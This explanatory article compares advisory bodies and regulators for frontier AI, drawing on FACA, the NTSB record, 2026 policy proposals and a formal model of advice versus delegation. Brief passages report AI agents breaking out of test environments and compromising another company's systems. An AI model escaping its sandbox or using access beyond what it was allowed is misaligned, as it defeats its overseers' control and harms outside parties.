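# Advisory bodies and regulators for advanced technology: powers, independence and the role of non-specialists

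## What is the difference between an advisory body and a regulator?

An advisory body gives opinions or recommendations that the decision-maker may lawfully reject. A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce binding rules, for example by licensing a product, ordering a company to stop or imposing a fine. Governments use both to bring outside judgement to technologies that few officials understand in detail, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and companies sometimes set up their own advisory bodies. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of which to use. The question is most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the firms that build these models usually know far more about them than the people who might object.

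Advisory bodies and regulators both read evidence, question companies and write reports, but they differ in what happens when they disagree with the party they oversee. Suppose a panel thinks a company's planned release of a new AI model is unsafe. If the panel is an advisory body, it can object in writing, but the company may release the model anyway. If the panel is a regulator with licensing power, the company breaks the law by going ahead.

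### A ladder of powers

Several other outcomes lie between those two. One way to rank them is by how hard they make it for the overseen party to carry on as before.

1. Advise when asked. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, mention the Grain Inspection Advisory Committee, which advises the US Department of Agriculture on its grain inspection services. If the department disagrees with the committee, it need do nothing.
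2. Advise on its own initiative. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, chooses when to speak up. In September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), it sent urgent recommendations to Philadelphia's regional transit authority about fires in an outdated type of railcar, while its investigation was still going on.
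3. Publish. The statute behind the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee requires the committee to report to the President and to several committees of Congress at least every three years. A President who rejects the advice then does so in front of people who have read it.
4. Demand information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, can make companies hand over non-public information for a study of their industry, even when it has no particular offence in view. The companies may dispute the study, but they cannot keep the agency in the dark.
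5. Oblige the decision-maker to respond. Under the U.S. Code's section *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none.
6. Trigger legal consequences. The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for punishing federal crimes. A judge may depart from them, but must first work out the sentence they point to and must give reasons for departing. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, describe guidelines of this sort as nonbinding or "semi-binding".
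7. License, stop or fine. No company may market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company that disagrees can argue or sue, but in the meantime it cannot sell.

"Advisory" and "regulatory" describe the two ends of this range of powers. A single body often has several of these powers, and it can have a strong one without having all the weaker ones.

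Strong legal powers do not guarantee a large effect. A fine that a company can easily afford may influence it less than an embarrassing recommendation from an advisory body. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2024 that many AI firms had grown so large that penalties from agencies like the FTC were little more than a routine expense. It attributed the FDA's strength to the agency's control of the one approval step that every drug must pass, and AI had no equivalent step at the time.

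### How a US advisory committee works

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers groups that advise the President or a federal agency and include at least one person from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. The Act's central rule, now in the U.S. Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), is that a committee advises while a federal official decides, unless Congress or the President specifically gives the committee more than an advisory role.

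A committee's charter sets out its objectives and scope, the official to whom it reports, its likely cost and how often it expects to meet. The committee may not meet until the agency has filed the charter, and the charter expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has fixed some other term.

FACA also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" for its function and the points of view at stake, a standard that has led to lawsuits. Agency heads normally choose the members. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that most outsiders join as either special government employees or representatives. Special government employees give their own best judgement and must disclose their finances. Representatives speak for a group, such as an industry or a trade union, and agencies do not check them for conflicts of interest because they are expected to be partial.

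Committee meetings are open to the public, and anyone may send in a statement. The agency announces each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. It can close part of a meeting, for instance to protect trade secrets, if it gives its reasons in writing. A committee on frontier AI would probably need that exception often, because much of what it wanted to see would be commercially sensitive.

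Finally, the committee cannot meet unless a government officer is present. *An overview*, from the GSA, the agency that administers FACA, lists calling and adjourning meetings and approving agendas among the officer's duties. Members who want to raise an awkward subject therefore need the consent of the agency they may be about to criticise, except on committees that advise the President, whose agendas don't need the officer's approval.

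What happens to advice depends on who receives it. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the President or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what action will follow or why none will. Stuessy and Marchsteiner found no similar requirement for other committees in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The executive can also abolish committees it chose to create. A 1993 executive order required agencies to abolish a third of these committees, and a 2019 order required the same until a new president revoked it in January 2021.

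### Where a regulator's power comes from

An agency head can set up an advisory committee with some paperwork and a public notice. A regulator needs authority from a legislature, because private companies have no duty to obey an official unless a law gives them one. In the United States, Congress passes a statute that creates an agency or gives a new task to an existing one, usually in fairly general terms. The agency then works out the details through rulemaking: it publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The final rule binds companies, but they can challenge it in court. The statute also provides enforcement powers. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA's powers include requiring approval before marketing, barring people and firms from the industry for illegal conduct, and alerting border officials to detain suspect imports.

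A gap in the statute is therefore a gap in the regulator's power, and two Supreme Court decisions have made such gaps harder for agencies to fill. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it settles a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. The AI Now Institute concluded that a statute for an AI regulator should expressly empower the agency to interpret unclear terms, but conceded that a court might still find that Congress had delegated too much power. This is awkward for AI because a law flexible enough to keep up with the technology will be ambiguous in places.

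The statute must also settle whom the regulator covers. An advisory committee can discuss "AI companies" without defining them, but a licensing agency needs a definition, and the boundary is far from obvious. The AI Now Institute points out that if every firm that develops an AI system for internal use counts, then Walmart is an AI company. Even a regulator with a good statute is still subject to politics, as disputes over whether a president may remove its head show.

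### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB falls between a purely advisory body and a regulator, and its long record gives some idea of how much a body can achieve without the power to issue orders. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974 because the department's own rules and operations might have contributed to the accidents under investigation. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board establishes the probable cause of an accident and then addresses its proposals to the organisations best able to act, which may be regulators, manufacturers or operators, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

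The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the Department of Transportation, so it is free to criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and found that weak FAA enforcement had contributed. But it could not order Boeing or the FAA to change anything. "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment", the board tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The FAA describes its own position similarly, saying that a recipient need not do what the board proposes but must reply and explain itself.

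Recipients of NTSB recommendations mostly comply. By the end of 2025 the NTSB had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000, and it reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives similar rates, between 80.5% and 82.5%, for every year from 1988 to 2008, but figures this steady are probably running totals. For 2025 alone, the annual report counts 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, while the board's website, as of August 2026, lists 67 and 9. Both pairs of figures imply that close to nine in ten were closed as acceptable.

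These figures probably overstate the board's influence somewhat. They leave out open recommendations, and the board can spend years pressing a reluctant recipient before it closes one. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with a reply that the board considered unacceptable, and it had closed only 36 recommendations to those recipients as acceptable during the year. The average also hides recipients that rarely comply. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (Trains.com, 2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. Some recipients would presumably have made the change anyway, so the 82% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often advice caused a change.

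After one accident, the NTSB got quick results where a willing official could act alone, but had to lobby where its advice needed legislation. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. That March the board issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route beside the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, in early 2026, contained 50 more. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill and that many of the safety gaps were no closer to being fixed. By the NTSB's own analysis, one of the bills would not even require the cockpit equipment that the board had recommended for receiving other aircraft's positions.

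The NTSB is not purely advisory, either. It cannot make an airline replace a faulty part, but it can rule on whether a pilot keeps a licence. It hears appeals from pilots and mariners when the FAA or the Coast Guard takes action against their certificates, and it closed 295 such aviation cases in 2025. It also recorded 356 safety improvements that year that came about without any formal recommendation. For example, Boston's transit authority began fitting cameras to its streetcars after investigators stressed their value.

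Astrachan and colleagues compared possible models for overseeing AI in criminal justice, including advisory committees, sentencing commissions and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They similarly argue that a body can have influence without binding authority if agencies have to respond to its advice, or if funding and purchasing rules depend on that advice. Their comparison is qualitative and was done by a student team, so the NTSB's numbers are better evidence for this point. However, the NTSB has been building its reputation since 1967, and a new AI panel would start without one.

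### Power and membership

A body's powers are separate from its membership, but arguments about AI oversight often confuse the two. If critics object that a panel's members have never trained a model, giving the panel a veto will not address their complaint. Nor will appointing better engineers help if the complaint is that the company can ignore the panel.

Reviewers fall into three groups. A specialist is expert in the technology under review. An expert from another field brings professional knowledge of, for example, law, statistics or ethics. A lay member is a member of the public with no professional tie to the field. The last two groups are both non-specialists, but they are included for different reasons, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

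Congress gave the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines nine voting members. Three are health professionals with expertise in childhood disease and vaccine reactions, three are attorneys, and three come from the general public. At least two of the public members must be legal representatives, in practice parents or guardians, of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. Several senior health officials attend without a vote.

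These labels depend on the technology. A paediatrician is a specialist on the vaccine commission but would be an expert from another field on an AI panel. A virologist is also an expert from another field when a panel consults them on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The virologist may know nothing about how the model works but know more than its developers about the most important part of the question.

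Expertise is also distinct from interest. The vaccine commission reserves one seat for a lawyer who represents injured people and another for a lawyer who represents manufacturers, so two members have the same kind of training but clients on opposite sides. A panel of AI specialists could be expert and still lean one way if all of them worked for developers. A lay member can have a stronger stake in the outcome than any other member, as the parent of an injured child does.

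## Should AI be overseen by advisers or by a regulator?

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three leading AI developers, had all called in writing for outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about whether the government should have the final say when a model does badly in a test.

Several people and companies have changed their minds about whether AI should be overseen by advisers or by a regulator. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models, a proposal that the AI Now Institute includes in its collection of calls for an "FDA for AI". In June 2026 OpenAI instead proposed a federal evaluator that could neither approve nor block a model. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from supporting only disclosure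 rules to asking the government to block dangerous releases. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had once proposed an advisory committee on AI, called in October 2026 for enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*).

### The case for advice

The best-known advisory proposal comes from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2023 he suggested that two Commerce Department agencies form a standing committee and bring the interested parties together as needed. The agencies were the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which works on communications policy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* reported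 the idea and added its own model, a federal board of outside experts on biosecurity. Thierer's committee was one part of a "soft law" approach that also relied on guidance documents, professional codes, insurance and private accreditation.

The R Street Institute, however, doubted that one committee should handle every AI question. Cantwell's earlier bill would have given 19 voting members, only five of them academics, a year and a half to study more than a dozen subjects, from investment to privacy to lost jobs. R Street's *Washington's growing AI anxiety*, written around 2018, proposed separate committees inside the agencies that already dealt with each subject. The Justice Department might have one on the use of AI to assess risk, and the Labor Department one on automation and hiring. R Street accepted that some work would overlap. The design suits particular uses of AI better than it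 suits frontier models, because a single model may be able to help with both hacking and biology before anyone has used it in any sector.

Speed is one of the better reasons supporters give for preferring advisory bodies to a regulator. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, compared possible homes for an AI authority in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023). It judged that a standalone agency would cost the most to set up and take longer, since it would start without any personnel, computing or legal departments. Legislation has since moved slowly too. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026 and split it up so that fewer committees would handle each part. Several of the pieces cleared a House committee in July, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached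 the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". That same month, by contrast, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

But the government's quickest intervention of the year was binding. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress. It could act at once because a law already gave it the power, so advice is faster than regulation only where no such law exists.

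Advisers can also change their minds without rulemaking, and in AI they would need to do so often. Thierer and Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, pointed out that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before they were finished. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, however, sees rulemaking as a protection. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that open consultation helps to prevent capture and lets companies plan ahead, whereas a body that can revise its standards at will is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. In AI that party is usually the developer, so advisers who skip rulemaking to save time also lose a protection against developers' influence.

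The argument about recruitment is weaker. Advisory bodies can use people who would never take a government job, and AI expertise has become concentrated in private companies, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a regulator can use the same people. The Special Competitive Studies Project considered staffing an authority with part-time contractors or with rotating fellows from industry and universities. It expected either arrangement to cost less than a large permanent staff and to bring in current knowledge. It also expected that a fellow might take one company's secrets back to a rival, and that a confidentiality agreement strict enough to prevent this might put off recruits. These benefits and problems come from the terms of employment, so they would be much the same whether or not the body could issue orders.

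A stronger argument is that advisers do less damage when they are wrong. According to Reason's article, the press and Congress will find out if an FDA official approves a drug that harms people, but nobody is blamed for delaying a drug that would have saved people, because nobody can name the patients who died. The article predicts that an AI licensing agency would become overcautious for the same reason. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects compulsory vetting to do little for security while harming innovation and competition, and the Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies that are out of political favour.

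The size of this advantage depends on the kind of mistake. If an adviser wrongly condemns a safe model, the company can release it anyway, so the mistake does little harm. If an adviser wrongly passes a dangerous model, the harm is as great as if a regulator had passed it. And if an adviser rightly condemns a dangerous model, the company may still release it. Advice is therefore the safer choice for someone who mainly fears false alarms.

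Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grants in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 these points persuaded Anthropic that early rules would probably miss the real risks, so it asked only for transparency. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

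Some supporters of advice also expect companies to be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and neither side has a comparison of what companies tell advisers with what they tell regulators. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers currently see what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. After a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory ones. But companies did disclose some of these incidents. After OpenAI reported one, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three more, later four.

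Finally, an advisory body issues no licence, so large companies cannot use a licence to keep out rivals or deflect blame. Thierer and Chilson argued that established AI firms would help write the first rules and would gain from any that raised their competitors' costs. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, revived the accusation in 2026 when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare small ones. Anthropic's plan covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Thresholds like these protect a start-up until it approaches the frontier. The testing requirement then works like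 a tollbooth, as Khan says of OpenAI's similar plan.

Advice can also protect companies if the law rewards them for following it. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) describes a bill under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office within NIST, would identify the industry's best practice on each type of risk. A company that matched it would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. Participation would be voluntary, and the standard would rise as the best companies improved. But because the standard is relative, if every developer handled a risk badly, the least bad would still be protected.

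### The case for binding power

Supporters of a regulator often begin by arguing that it would shift the burden of proof to companies. Under an advisory system, a company may release a model unless somebody persuades it not to, whereas an approval system such as the FDA's requires the company to show beforehand that its product is acceptable. Unresolved doubts therefore delay a release only under the approval system. The AI Now Institute identified this shift as the main promise of an FDA-style agency for AI, but warned that approval could shrink to "check-box certification", draw attention away from laws that agencies could already enforce, and invite regulatory capture. Critics of regulation also warn of capture, but AI Now treats it as a reason to design the agency carefully.

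*Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published in 2023 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that existing agencies would deal with AI piecemeal, under statutes written for an industrial economy; the FTC's main law dates from 1914. It proposed a new agency that would identify a risk and judge its size, then bring in industry experts to work with its own staff on a code of conduct. The agency would decide whether the code was good enough, check whether companies were following it, and penalise those that were not. Much of this work would resemble that of an advisory committee, but the agency could also enforce the result. The weak point is the drafting stage, where the companies with the most expertise would also have the most to gain from a lenient code.

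Thierer and Chilson objected to any agency of this breadth. They accepted that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argued that dozens of agencies already have the knowledge needed to judge its use in policing, transport or music, and that a regulator with authority over all of these uses would be a "shadow legislator". This is a good objection to an agency for AI in general, but a much weaker one to a regulator limited to frontier models, because whether a model can help someone to attack a power grid is a technical question with the same answer in every sector.

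*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) directly challenges advisory oversight. It defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use this capacity when they should have. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit, publish or recommend has no control. The paper applies this test to the leading AI companies and finds that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but in most cases cannot stop the companies from acting.

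Advisers by definition lack control, but that does not settle the argument, because they may still have a good deal of influence. The NTSB has no control in this sense, yet most recipients carry out its recommendations. An AI panel would have a harder job, however. The NTSB usually makes its recommendations after a crash, when the cause is known and the public is angry. A panel that wanted to hold back an AI model would have to make its case before any harm had happened, on disputed evidence, to a company losing money with each week of delay.

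Rosenbacke and colleagues also caution against expecting too much of binding power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. In their account, bank supervisors rely on questions and warnings far more often than on orders, and the warnings work because banks know that an order could follow. If so, an AI regulator with a credible power to stop a release would spend most of its time giving advice.

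Advice without such a power behind it is easy to ignore, even when it comes from the government's own experts. CAISI tested Anthropic's model shortly before the government forced the model offline in June, but the results seem to have had little influence on that decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Advisers also cannot compel information. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet traffic from AI agents in the company's test systems, but they did not understand its significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of another company's systems. The engineers had full access, so an outside panel that relied on the company's reports would have taken at least as long. Nat Purser, from a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that as models become more powerful, they are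 harder to oversee and their reasons for acting are harder to understand (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

This is a good argument for the power to demand information, but it does not show that the same body needs the power to stop a release. Congress could require companies to report incidents and open their records to a panel that could only give advice.

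Competition between companies is a reason to give an overseer binding power, even if every company acts in good faith. Suppose that every leading developer privately agrees that the industry is moving too fast. A company that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier, while its rivals carry on and the world is no safer, so each keeps going. A panel that advises them all to slow down is repeating what they already believe. Its advice does not change what each company stands to lose by going first, whereas a rule that binds every company at once does, because no company has to go first.

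In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and several rival leaders agreed. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress for compulsory national rules. President Trump was not persuaded, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

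The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule can burden rivals more than its sponsors, but it doesn't answer the argument about the race. A better objection is that an American regulator cannot bind a Chinese developer. Amodei concedes that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and thinks broader global agreement is unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have accepted checks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. A national regulator could end the race among American companies, which would help, but ending the race between countries would need a treaty.

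### Proposals between the two

Most of the detailed plans published in 2026 combine advice with some compulsion. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI for testing before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and skill. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, much as the Secretary of Transportation must respond to the NTSB's recommendations. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

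That last provision worries Khan, whose critique shares the title of OpenAI's plan. The requirement depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with every release, so a government could weaken it without changing the law by underfunding the office. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, long before anyone has worked out how to measure those risks. The state rules would then be gone before the federal ones worked.

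Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposes oversight that is advisory at first and compulsory later. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could enter the US market. Hassabis told Axios that the body could be running within "months", ideally before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

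This sequence makes sense if the tests are the main obstacle, and they may well be. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier assessment. They say that models outgrow the tests, results lack proper statements of uncertainty, and a certificate covers a system that may change the next week. A regulator that blocked releases on such evidence would make many mistakes. The difficulty is deciding when the tests are good enough. Companies have a reason to say "not yet", and Hassabis does not say who would overrule them.

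A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory without any formal decision. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security observed that the order nonetheless laid the groundwork for a compulsory system by providing for a government benchmark for dangerous cybersecurity abilities. The International Center for Law and Economics paper *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warned that voluntary systems can harden over time, especially if their standards are classified or opaque. By the end of the month the government had taken Fable offline, and OpenAI had limited a new model to a small group of companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime. A company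 in that position lacks both the freedom that advice is supposed to leave it and the published criteria and reasons that a licensing statute would normally require. The Cato Institute's fear of political punishment seems to apply at least as well to this informal pressure as to an agency with a clear legal mandate.

Other plans would give the government binding power from the start, but over only a few decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay, would let the government block or deter a release on four grounds: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Outside evaluators would assess the models, and fines would rise with repeated violations. Amodei wants the law to protect against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic also accepts that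 governments could begin with a lighter version and tighten it as testing improves, so its position is closer to Hassabis's than the comparison with aviation regulators suggests.

The Frontier Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced in July 2026, divides the powers differently. Licensed private organisations would assess the developers. Under the earlier draft, companies would have had to hire such an auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Commerce, however, could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". So the everyday oversight would be advisory and the emergency power binding. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" could delay action until it is too late, because nobody can recall the copies once a company has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. A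 looser test would catch more dangerous models, but it would give officials more room to block models for bad reasons.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would compel AI developers to share information before Congress decides on further powers. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a federal testing programme before release and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or face daily fines. The Energy Department would use what it learned to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, giving Congress better evidence than it has now.

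No frontier safety bill of this kind had become federal law by early December 2026. The September accord relies on voluntary measures, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives cannot be trusted to do so. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, though divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states may well act first.

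## When does it pay to let experts decide instead of only advising?

Under OpenAI's plan, federal experts would give advice on a model and its developer would then decide whether to release it, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block some releases. Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the early 1980s, in which a decision-maker can either hear an expert's advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. The expert understands the matter better but wants a somewhat different outcome.

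### The model

Suppose a minister has to set the conditions for releasing an AI model, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 1. With full information the minister would choose x, but the minister doesn't know x and thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An expert panel knows x exactly, but it is more cautious and would prefer x + b, where b is the size of the disagreement. If x is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the panel wants 0.5. The same results would hold, with the direction reversed, for a panel that leaned towards industry and wanted x − b.

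The strictness finally chosen is denoted by a. The minister's loss is (a − x)² and the panel's is (a − x − b)², so a large miss counts for much more than a small one. Both the minister and the panel know b. A better arrangement gives the minister a lower average loss over all possible values of x.

A minister who decides alone does best to choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A minister who delegates gets x + b, so the loss is always b².

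Advice is less straightforward, because the minister has reason to doubt it. Suppose the panel wants a decision 0.1 higher than the minister does (b = 0.1), and the minister acts on whatever exact number it reports. A panel that knew x to be 0.4 would then report 0.5 and get its way. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the panel would add 0.2 instead, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the minister can still believe a panel that reports only which of several ranges x lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected an error in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

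When b is 0.1, the panel can report one of two ranges for x, 0 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 1. The minister then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A panel that knows x is 0.2 wants the minister to choose 0.3. It cannot get 0.3 by exaggerating slightly, because the only other choice is 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. The panel therefore truthfully reports the low range.

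For this to work, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and they must fit on a scale of length 1. The maximum number of ranges is therefore the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. As the disagreement b grows, fewer ranges fit and the advice gets vaguer. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left, and the expert can say only that x is between 0 and 1.

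The loss from relying on advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss if the N ranges were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), a draft on the regulation of financial advisers, uses this formula to compare advice with delegation.

| Disagreement b | Ranges N | Cost of advice | Cost of delegation | Cost of deciding alone |
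|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

When the panel's bias, b, is 0.1, the minister's expected loss is about 0.031 with advice and 0.010 with delegation. At b = 0.3 the panel's advice carries no information, and the minister loses less by deciding alone (0.083) than by delegating (0.090). The losses from deciding alone and delegating are equal when b is about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Just below that point, the minister should still delegate, even though the panel's advice would carry no information.

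### The awkward result for advisory bodies

In this model, delegation is better than advice whenever the advice is informative at all. The loss under advice exceeds the loss under delegation, b², by 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive for every N of 2 or more. The panel gains too, since it gets exactly the decision it wants.

A minister who keeps the final say will adjust the panel's advice to correct for its bias, so the panel protects itself by being vague. If the panel decides instead, its decisions have a small, steady bias from the minister's point of view, but they use everything the panel knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegation also beats advice more generally, as long as the conflict between the two sides is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. The advantage of delegation is proportionally greatest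 when the two sides almost agree, which is also when keeping the panel advisory looks most harmless. When b, the size of the conflict, is 0.01, the minister's expected loss is 33 times as large with advice as with delegation.

The expert in the model is whoever knows most, which for frontier AI is usually the developer. The model therefore favours letting developers decide, rather than a regulator, provided that b, the gap between their interests and the public's, is small enough. A company that loses money with each week of delay probably has a large b. The model also counts only the decision-maker's losses, so when a panel advises a company and the company decides, an arrangement that suits the company may still be bad for the public.

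### Limits, vetoes and what the expert knows

The minister can do better than full delegation by limiting how strict the cautious panel can be. For b up to 0.5, the best rule lets the panel choose any strictness up to 1 − b, which reduces the average loss to b² − 4b³/3. This ceiling matters only when x is above 1 − 2b. In those cases x averages 1 − b, so the ceiling equals the minister's own best guess. At b = 0.1 the ceiling reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.0100 under full delegation to 0.0087. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 when the minister decides alone. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other binding rule does better, even one that uses chance.

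They also studied a neutral mediator who hears the expert and makes a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject. Mediation does better than direct talks only when b lies between 1/8 and 1/2, and only if the mediator adds some randomness to what it passes on. A mediator who relays the expert's report, in full or with details left out, adds nothing, since the expert could have left out the same details.

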